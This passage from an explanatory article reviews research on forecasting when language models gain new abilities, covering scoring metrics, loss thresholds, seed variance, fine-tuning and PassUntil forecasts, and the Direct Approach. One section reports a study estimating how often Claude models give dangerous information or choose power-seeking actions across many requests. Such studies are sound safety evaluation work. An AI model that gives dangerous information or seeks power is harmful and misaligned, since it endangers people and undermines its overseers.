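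Schaeffer and colleagues next examined the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them occurred under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the right option has the highest probability. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump in an image model by choosing a strict enough metric, which shows that scoring can create a jump but not how often it has done so in language models.

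*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises several objections. Token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The accuracy curves with extra test questions look smooth partly because they use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. The cutoff for counting a BIG-Bench result as emergent, an emergence score of 100, was also strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four successive models would give only 8.5.

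A softer metric can also fail to track the ability people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a word-unscrambling task on which exact-match accuracy jumps. Token edit distance improved steadily and then levelled off, and it correlated only weakly with exact match.

### When only the finished task counts

Users often need the whole task done. A program that fails to run is of little use even if 19 of its 20 functions are correct, and an attacker who completes only 19 of the 20 steps of a break-in has failed. Exact match is the right metric for such tasks, and the rise from 1% to 82% in the table is a real change in what the model can do, whatever its cause.

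Schaeffer and colleagues' argument still helps forecasters, because a gain can be both steep and predictable. If success per step in small models rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, a forecaster who measured it could have expected the steep part of the curve. Recording only finished tasks would have shown 0%, 1% and 12% for the same models.

The forecast is still fragile. A model finishes 29% of tasks at 94% per step and 44% at 96%. The average step rate may also mislead if tasks differ in difficulty. If a model gets 99% of steps right on half the tasks and 81% on the other half, its average is 90%, for which the table gives 12% of tasks finished. It would actually finish about 42%, nearly all of them from the easy half. A model that corrects its own mistakes will also finish more tasks than the formula predicts. It therefore seems wise to compare the predicted and observed whole-task rates on models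 that finish at least some tasks.

Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete, because many of the jumps they reported are on multiple-choice tests, where the model picks one answer and there is no chain of token probabilities to multiply.

### How wrong answers weaken the link with scale

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for one by tracing how a score is calculated. The calculation starts with the log-probability a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. Taking the exponential gives the probability. Dividing that by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share among them. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest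 and 0 if not.

Schaeffer and colleagues used five model families and a dozen benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute at each step from log-probability to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 between compute and log-probability. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities didn't change this figure, because it kept the models in the same order. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options cut the figure to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

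The damage occurs where the wrong answers enter the calculation. This invented question has four options and three models of increasing size.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two options together | Right answer's share | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | Yes |
| Medium | 6% | 10% | 4% | 30% | No |
| Large | 20% | 10% | 10% | 50% | Yes |

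Only the first column of probabilities follows a simple trend. The right answer's probability rises at every step, tenfold overall, and its loss falls from 5.6 to 4.1 to 2.3 bits. But the mark goes from correct to wrong and back, because the medium model has learned to give one wrong answer a substantial probability and has not yet learned to reject it.

In this study, using a continuous metric did not restore the correlation with compute. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct values. Its correlation with compute was no stronger than that of the right answer's share of the probability, and sometimes slightly weaker, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. This qualifies the 2023 result, in which replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score removed the jumps in the performance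 of Google's LaMDA models. A smooth metric can remove a jump from a curve without making the curve easier to extrapolate.

These correlations are for single questions, which are noisier than a benchmark's average. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging doesn't cancel the fluctuations, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the result only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. It's unclear whether this would work. Right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together, as Xia and colleagues had found, but the probabilities of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

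### Thresholds in the loss

The best evidence that some sudden gains remain when the metric changes comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 3 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest. About every 43 billion tokens during training, they tested each model on 12 benchmarks, six in each language.

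The scores of all three models fell on one curve for each benchmark when plotted against pretraining loss, and each curve had one of two shapes. On most benchmarks, the scores did not fall on one curve when plotted against compute.

| Shape of the curve | English benchmarks | Chinese benchmarks | Correlation of score with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains from the start | TriviaQA, HellaSwag, RACE, WinoGrande | NLPCC-KBQA, ClozeT, CLUEWSC, C3 | −0.96 to −0.99 |
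| At chance until the loss reached about 2.2 | MMLU, GSM8K | C-Eval, GSM8K-Chinese | −0.83 to −0.90 |

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens. Their results fell on the same curves, and all stayed near chance on the four benchmarks in the second row. A forecaster with only these 28 models would have had steady trends to extrapolate for eight benchmarks but none for the other four.

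To test whether the scoring method had caused the thresholds, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right answer, and the threshold stayed where it was. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but they point out that a model can improve this score without learning which answers are right. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models got there only after passing the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the improvement reported in the 2023 analysis of LaMDA was of this kind, since by their reckoning only the largest model had a better Brier score than random guessing.

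They therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols, with performance scaled so that guessing scores zero,

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise.

The loss threshold is η, and f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training data, the usual loss formula reduces to L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ combines the irreducible loss with the loss from limited data. The smallest model with the ability then has

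N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Suppose η is 2.2, α is 0.3 and L∞ is 1.8. If a developer adds enough data to lower L∞ to 1.7, the required number of parameters falls by about half. This would explain how a smaller model can have an ability that a larger one lacks, as PaLM did on the 14 BIG-Bench tasks.

The result has limits that matter for forecasting. Scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so a forecaster with a few models just past that point could extend the curve. Du and colleagues checked continuous metrics only on the two exam benchmarks. GSM8K requires several reasoning steps and an exact answer, so errors compounding across steps could still explain its flat stretch. The 2.2 threshold is also specific to one tokenizer and one mixture of text, so it can't be applied to another developer's models.

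The models might have improved on the two exam benchmarks by learning to answer with a letter rather than by learning the subjects. RACE, a reading test, is evidence against this because it has a similar format and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues think scores rose earlier on RACE because it is easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer.

Nobody could confirm the thresholds on other developers' models at the time, because the largest model in the public Pythia series never scored above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also cites work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity but very different emergent abilities after the kind of data was changed.

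### A threshold in very small models

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found similar thresholds in a fully controlled setting. They trained small transformers, one with 2.4 million parameters, to continue sequences of points. Each sequence has its own fixed rotation, which takes each point to the next. The training examples switched between several sequences and marked each switch with a label, so the model had to use the label to recall which sequence to resume. They measured squared error, which is continuous.

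Error on the first point after a label stayed high for more than 10 million training examples and then dropped sharply, while error on the second point began to fall much earlier. This seems to be because the first point can be predicted only from the label, while the second can be predicted by checking which earlier sequence fits the first point. When Daniels and colleagues substituted the wrong label late in training, error on the first point rose sharply and error on the second barely changed. They also looked for the internal connections that mattered to each prediction in one trained model, and the two sets did not overlap.

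Larger models acquired both skills after fewer examples. But at the same pretraining loss, models of all four sizes performed about equally well. They began to recall the first point at a loss of about 0.065 and to predict the second at slightly more than 0.1. The exception was the smallest model, which in one version of the test began to recall the first point at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. These losses are squared errors, so they can't be compared with Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2.

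OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, behaved similarly when translating from English to Spanish. Daniels and colleagues gave it two worked examples, labeled "X:" and "Y:" instead of with the languages' names. Success on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while success on the second was higher and rose gradually. When they used "English:" and "Spanish:" as labels, success on the first token caught up with success on the second. The model could already translate before the jump but could not infer from the "X:" and "Y:" examples that it was supposed to. A forecaster who had tested only those examples would have dated the ability too late.

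### Is the jump visible across many models?

Two further studies, both described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reached different results. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how much of them models remembered. Memory jumped at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mixture, even when they measured it by loss on held-out text. Sun and Wang (2025) examined public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump with model size on any of the twelve.

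The leaderboard result is compatible with the thresholds. It pools models with different training data and post-training, so each may cross a threshold at a different size. Many sharp steps at different sizes average out to a gradual slope. That slope is the relevant curve for forecasting the typical model of a given size, but a developer forecasting its own next model needs the step curve for its own models.

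### Random seeds and two clusters of outcomes

Most curves of this kind show a single training run at each model size, but a random seed sets each run's starting parameters and the order of its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated training with hundreds of seeds and found that, for some abilities, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

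In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others could not, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose without such a jump.

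Suppose that successful training runs score 80% and failed runs score zero, and that 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average scores are then 8%, 24%, 40% and 56%. A developer who trains one model at each size might see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and another using different seeds might see 0%, 80%, 0% and 80%. Both would see real differences between their models, but neither curve would show that the chance of success rises steadily with size.

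The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the right answer, so harsh scoring did not create them. However, one change was abrupt even in the full distribution. Successful runs appeared only in models with at least three layers or, in another series, at least two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so a forecaster with one run per size would have put the minimum too high.

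Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Model and share of MMLU in the training data | Result over 80 seeds |
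|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, 5% | Most near zero |
| 0.5 billion parameters, 10% | One cluster near zero, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters, more than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 10% | All around or above 25% |

The two clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but the distribution of loss on the training data across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. This is direct evidence that models with nearly the same average loss can differ in whether they have an ability.

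It's less clear how much seeds matter for the largest models. The models in the Qwen experiment split mainly on whether they answered with a valid letter, which is a fairly shallow skill, and resetting two layers is only a rough imitation of pretraining from scratch. Larger models also succeeded more consistently. But developers usually train a leading model once, so outsiders, and perhaps the developers themselves, don't know what a second run would have scored. Near a threshold, a forecast should therefore give a probability of success as well as an expected score.

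### Why average loss hides a new skill

A model can gain a skill suddenly without visibly changing its loss curve, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and, once learned, saves 5 bits on each of them, enough to raise the probability of the right token from 1.6% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.0005 bits per token. At four bytes per token, this is about 0.0001 bits per byte, far below the 0.002 by which *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* found that a model's measured compression varied between samples of web text. If the loss were 3 bits per token, even a good forecast, off by 0.7%, would miss by about 40 times as much as the skill contributes.

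Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that prediction depends on many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. In their theory, how often each skill is useful follows a power law, and models learn the most useful skills first. Loss then falls smoothly with scale even though the model gains each skill all at once.

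A simple version shows how this works. Let each token depend on exactly one skill, and let the k-th most common skill decide a share 1/(k(k+1)) of all tokens, which is half of them for the first skill, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Each missing skill costs 5 bits on its tokens. The shares of the skills a model hasn't learned add up neatly, and after n skills the excess loss is

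5/(n + 1) bits per token.

This is 0.5 bits after 9 skills and 0.05 after 99. The hundredth skill, which decides about one token in 10,000, lowers it by 0.0005. The curve looks like an ordinary scaling law, and a forecaster could extend it confidently without knowing what the hundredth skill was.

The theory is a simplification, since most tokens depend on several skills and skills build on each other. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some individual tokens dropped abruptly at a certain size of Pythia model, while the loss on others declined gradually. This would fit a mixture of tokens that need one skill and tokens that need many. If the theory is roughly right, the average loss indicates about how many skills a model has. Predicting when a model will gain a particular skill would also require knowing how often the training data require that skill, and nobody has a list of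 those frequencies.

The formation of induction heads does show in the average loss. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Mrs". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that in models with at least two layers, these heads form within a short period early in training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

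The bump is visible because repetition is so common in text that the skill affects a large share of tokens. A skill used mainly for finding flaws in cryptographic code could form just as quickly and leave no visible bump. Induction heads also provide stronger evidence for a real jump, because researchers can point to the part of the model that changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists them among abilities that rely on a different kind of mechanism from the one smaller models use.

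### Testing a reported jump

Suppose a developer's 10-billion-parameter model completes 2% of a set of 20-step tasks, and its 100-billion-parameter model completes 38%. The easiest check is to rescore the saved outputs by step. If the smaller model got 82% of steps right and the larger one 95%, multiplying those rates over 20 steps gives roughly the observed results. If the smaller model got only 50% right, accuracy on individual steps rose a great deal, and the developer should find out which steps improved. The new metric has to measure something useful, so counting correct steps is better than counting matching characters.

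Testing the weaker model on more tasks also helps, because two successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Gains on easy questions and losses on hard ones may cancel out, so that the average stays flat and then seems to jump, and breaking the results down by difficulty can reveal this. Trying a few different prompts will show whether the smaller model had the ability but misinterpreted the request, as OLMo-2 did with the unlabelled translations.

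The next check is to plot the scores against pretraining loss, using checkpoints from both training runs. The finished models give only two points, which will look like a jump if they are far enough apart, and the checkpoints fill in the gap. If both models start to improve at the same loss, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, that loss is an estimate of the threshold and should carry over to models of other sizes trained on the same data. If they start to improve at different losses, something other than average loss is affecting the scores, and a forecast based on average loss will be unreliable for this task.

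Then the developer can repeat the training with other seeds, at the sizes where this is affordable, because one run is weak evidence. If 30% of runs at some size would succeed, four runs have a 24% chance of all failing, and eight have a 6% chance. Where full runs cost too much, Zhao and colleagues' method of resetting the last layers is a partial substitute. The developer should report the results as a distribution, since an average score of 40% can mean that every model scores about 40% or that two in five do well and the rest fail.

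In the last check, the developer measures the loss on only the tokens that decide the task, such as the digit that completes a sum, the first token of a translation or the line of code that fixes a bug. For multiple-choice questions, the developer also measures the probability of each wrong option. If the loss on the deciding tokens was already falling in the smaller models, the ability was developing before the score moved, and a forecaster could have predicted the gain with methods that measure progress too small to change the score. If that loss stayed flat in every run until the pretraining loss reached about the same value, and then fell, the jump is real, and a forecaster could not have predicted it from the smaller models' scores or average loss.

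## Predicting an ability before any model shows it

When no existing model can do a task, a forecaster has no scores to extrapolate. The forecaster can still extrapolate the loss, but can't tell from a loss value which abilities the model will have. For example, a forecaster who knew that a planned model would reach 0.50 bits per byte still couldn't tell from that figure whether it would find flaws in software.

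### What a loss value leaves open

The objection goes back to arguments over GPT-3. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text used to compare language models, GPT-3 was perhaps a year or two ahead of the trend. A forecaster in 2018 could have extended the trend and come close to GPT-3's score. But nobody could have predicted from the trend or the score that the model would pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, or which ability would come next.

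Mahoney's argument that a perfect model of human text would pass the Turing test applies only to a perfect model, and no similar argument covers moderate improvements in loss. The definition of loss doesn't indicate, for example, how low a model's loss must be before it can do original research in neuroscience. Some abilities might depend on the last small reductions in loss before the entropy floor, which would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

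OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models in November 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Mowshowitz reports. That seems a fair description of the record for new abilities, but it is weaker evidence about what forecasting can do, because the lack of a forecast counts against a method only if someone tried to make one. People who trust trends reply that they extrapolate task scores as well as perplexity, and that anyone who expects a jump should name it in advance. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores partly supports their view, though the smaller models used for that forecast could already solve some of the problems.

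An ability is harder to predict when every model seems to lack it. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways of getting information from such models.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of one task, can bring out an ability that a model doesn't show when only prompted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to forecast loss thresholds. They worked with the public OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with copies saved during training. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. When prompted with a few examples, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or very near chance on all four, while the two larger models rose above chance before the end of training.

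Snell and colleagues describe the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0).

B is the score at chance, L is the pretraining loss, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss threshold. Fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models show the ability, and more examples raise it further. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune many saved copies of the small model on different amounts of data, down to a few hundred examples.
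2. Fit a curve for how the threshold depends on the number of examples D, in the form E(D) = k (log D)^α + C.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

Suppose the threshold is 2.20 nats after fine-tuning on 4,096 examples and 2.14 nats after fine-tuning on 512. If α is 1, each eightfold cut in the number of examples lowers the threshold by 0.06 nats, so the predicted threshold for a prompt with eight examples is 2.02 nats.

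On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the one observed in the larger models. Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest small models from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, the first model with the ability used 4.3 and 3.9 times the compute of the strongest model needed for a successful forecast. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, the ratios were only 2.3 and 1.9. One GSM8K forecast failed, probably because of noise, although another based on weaker models had succeeded.

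Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models, they predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats below the largest model's. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

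The same conversion suggests that 0.1 nats is a loose standard for success. If 0.15 nats corresponds to 4.6 times as many parameters, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly three times as many. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error were as large as much of the lead it was supposed to give, though many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

The method also needs solved examples, which may not exist for a new ability. MMLU has no training set of the usual kind, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on a separate set. They warn that fine-tuning on one task may help less with work that combines many skills, such as an AI agent's. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there. In either case, the fine-tuned score is useful for a dangerous ability, because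 anyone with the weights could do the same fine-tuning.

### Measuring very low success rates

A score of zero can hide a success rate of one in 10,000. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates with a method they call PassUntil. The model answers the same question again and again until r answers have passed, where r is 1 or 2, or until it reaches a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They then fit the law

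success rate = exp(−c N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters. It has the same form as OpenAI's law for coding scores, with model size in place of compute.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on code mixed with general text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion on tests including Date Understanding, where the model works out a date from a description, and Emoji Movie, where it names a film from a row of emoji. One version of the forecast fitted a single curve to each test. The other fitted a curve to each question, and used the loss on the correct answer when the models succeeded too rarely on that question.

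| Test and series | Actual rate | One curve per test | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the relative error of the best forecast. The same method's forecast for Emoji Movie was off by 19%. The forecasts also extended only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit and about 2.6 times the compute, since the amount of data grew with model size. The study gives good evidence that small models make measurable progress at success rates ordinary tests record as zero, but little evidence about forecasts for much larger models.

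Some tasks didn't follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to infer an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rose faster than the law predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers could fit a more flexible curve to these results afterwards, but had not predicted them.

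Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the law, the hardest one eventually holds back the whole task, so success speeds up less than the law predicts. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the best one decides the result. In an invented example, one mechanism succeeds 0.012%, 0.075%, 0.32% and 1.0% of the time in four models, each ten times the size of the last. A second mechanism improves faster. It almost never succeeds in the first two models, but succeeds 0.17% of the time in the third and 7.7% in the fourth. A forecaster with only the first three models would see just the first mechanism, find a perfect fit and predict 1.0% for the fourth model, when the true rate would be 7.7%. This explanation remains a guess, since the only test was whether a curve with two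 mechanisms fitted the data.

PassUntil works only where guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests, and it needs a quick way to check each answer. It can also be expensive. At a dollar per attempt on a long task, 100,000 attempts at a single question cost $100,000. Stopping after only a few successes also biases the estimate. If sampling stops at r = 2 successes after K attempts and the true rate is low, r/K averages almost twice the true rate, while (r − 1)/(K − 1) would be correct on average. The bias affects both the forecast and the measured result, so it matters less for comparing the two than for estimating the rate itself.

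### Rare behaviours in an existing model

An ability may also seem absent because nobody has asked for it in the right way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a model will show a behaviour across far more requests than a developer can test. The forecasts apply to one existing model and don't extend to a larger one.

Researchers measure the probability that the model responds to each request with a given behaviour. They fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, using a scale on which such a line means that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability among many more requests. If the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 requests and 1% among 1,000, the forecast is about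 4.6% among 10,000 and 13% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time, but the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Their forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Their method was more accurate for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where its forecasts of the highest probability missed by an average of 5 percentage points.

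These forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. People trying to misuse a model will change their approach when one fails, and the study does not cover this. The method can still correct the starting point of a forecast about larger models. If a behaviour is rare rather than absent in today's model, forecasters need to predict how fast its rate will grow, which is easier to study.

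### Reading a model's probabilities on expert solutions

Patel and colleagues take measures from expert solutions that can also improve while a model still fails a task. They calculate ten measures for each of a solution's last 1,000 tokens, including the loss and the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions. Combining these with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 metrics.

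Patel and colleagues' comparison of 18 reasoning models shows how much the choice of metric matters. They chose and fitted metrics using four hard benchmarks, then used them to rank the models on two others. The figures are average rank correlations between these rankings and the models' actual scores.

| Basis for the ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
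| Best single metric | 0.54 |
| Three metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 metrics combined | 0.81 |

Measuring loss on expert solutions instead of web text did not by itself improve predictions. The improvement came from other measures, especially from combining them, and combining them requires scores on related tasks. With those scores, a forecaster can rank models on a new task without running it, but the ranking doesn't show when a model will first succeed.

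The forecast covered an 18-fold increase in compute within one training run of OLMo-3-7B, from 80,000 steps to 1.4 million, rather than extending from small models to large ones. Forecasts from the metrics were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points across ten multiple-choice tests, compared with 5.9 for general loss and 5.5 for compute. The metrics gave the most accurate forecasts on five tests, including MMLU, where they were off by 0.1 points. On OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact.

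Patel and colleagues forecast the metrics, but not the scores, on six hard reasoning tests over a roughly fourfold increase in compute. The metrics followed smooth curves, which is encouraging for predicting abilities that are still absent. But if every model scores zero, a forecaster can see from the metrics that the models are getting closer to the experts' solutions but can't tell how close they must get before they start to succeed. Scores on an easier version of the task could help, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that uses such simpler tasks as predictors.

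### The Direct Approach

All these methods begin with a particular task or behaviour. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, instead try to give the loss itself a practical meaning. Their method, the Direct Approach, uses excess loss to estimate how much text a judge would need to tell a model's writing from a person's.

An ideal judge deciding whether a human or a model wrote a text would know the exact probabilities that both give to every token. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after each token. On average, the log odds move towards the right answer by the excess loss per token. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3, nats of evidence, so the judge needs about 300 tokens if the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token. Halving the excess loss doubles the number of tokens needed, as Liu also points out in *Predicting AGI by the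 Turing Test*.

Human judges miss much of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need a fixed multiple of the ideal judge's text, called the slowdown factor, so that

tokens needed = slowdown × ln(odds) / excess loss.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, taken from a poll of the research group's staff. At 0.01 nats, a human judge would then need about 16,000 tokens, or nearly three average-length scientific papers.

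The next assumption is that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if nobody can tell its work from theirs. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. A model can also be competent but easy to recognise, for example because it plays better than any person. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute required, and a model might reach the same ability with much less.

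Barnett and Besiroglu convert text length to compute with the loss formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models. Under this formula, halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute, even when developers split the compute optimally between model size and data. The compute estimate is therefore extremely sensitive to the slowdown factor. The table uses Epoch AI's constants, an average paper length of 5,600 tokens and odds of 20 to 1. Its slowdown factors are close to the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of Epoch AI's distribution.

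| Slowdown factor | Highest excess loss allowed (nats per token) | Training operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 10³⁴ |
| 53 | 0.028 | 10²⁹ |
| 290 | 0.155 | 10²⁵ |

The estimate varies by about nine orders of magnitude depending on a parameter that nobody has measured. To narrow the parameter's range, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word until they are 90% sure who wrote it. They also propose checking the whole method on games such as chess and Go, where the compute needed for human-level play is already known. As of their 2023 paper, they had not yet tested the method.

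The method also needs an accurate entropy floor. If the target is 0.028 nats above the floor and the estimated floor is off by up to 0.02, the true excess could be from 0.008 to 0.048 nats. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of this floor varied widely even between samples of similar training runs.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the approach elegant but questions several of its assumptions. The calculation treats language as ergodic, roughly meaning that one long enough text has the same statistics as the language as a whole. Sempere doubts that this holds for papers with new discoveries. The calculation also assumes a constant slowdown for human judges, but judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and real judges sometimes take evidence as pointing the wrong way. An average rate of evidence is also a poor description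 of a model that writes almost perfectly but occasionally makes an obvious mistake, because the judge learns little from thousands of tokens and then identifies the model from a single one.

Pretraining loss also differs from the judge's task because it measures how fast evidence builds up when the judge reads human text, not the model's. For the model's text, the rate depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the other direction. A model could therefore predict human writing well and still start making recognisable errors when it continues from its own writing.

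The choice of text is just as uncertain. The Chinchilla formula describes general internet text, while the target is scientific work. A reader commenting on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's plainer account of the method, asks whether more data unrelated to science could keep lowering the overall loss without improving scientific ability. Barnett also treats writing a good paper as a stand-in for the hypotheses and experiments behind it. He thinks the approach will most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

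Epoch AI combined the method with assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, and lowered the compute estimate because it is an upper bound. This gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration of what extrapolation gives, not as its overall view. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns one distant point on the loss axis and doesn't identify the abilities that appear before it.

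### What each method needs

The methods suit different forecasters, because they need different materials and extrapolate over different things.

| Method | Task material | Access to models | Longest distance tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds of solved examples or more | Weights of many saved copies | 4.3 times the compute |
| PassUntil | Questions with an automatic check | Up to 100,000 answers per question | 1.6 times the parameters |
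| Rare behaviours | Many requests of one kind | Token probabilities or repeated answers | About 1,000 times the requests, same model |
| Expert solutions | Written solutions and scores on related tasks | Token probabilities | 18 times the compute, same training run |
| Direct Approach | A length of text that stands for the ability | Losses of a series of models, and the entropy floor | Untested |

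A model's developer can use any of these methods. Outsiders can apply PassUntil to a model they can access only through a paid service, but they can fine-tune saved copies only if the developer releases them, as OpenLLaMA's did. Only the Direct Approach requires knowing the entropy floor.

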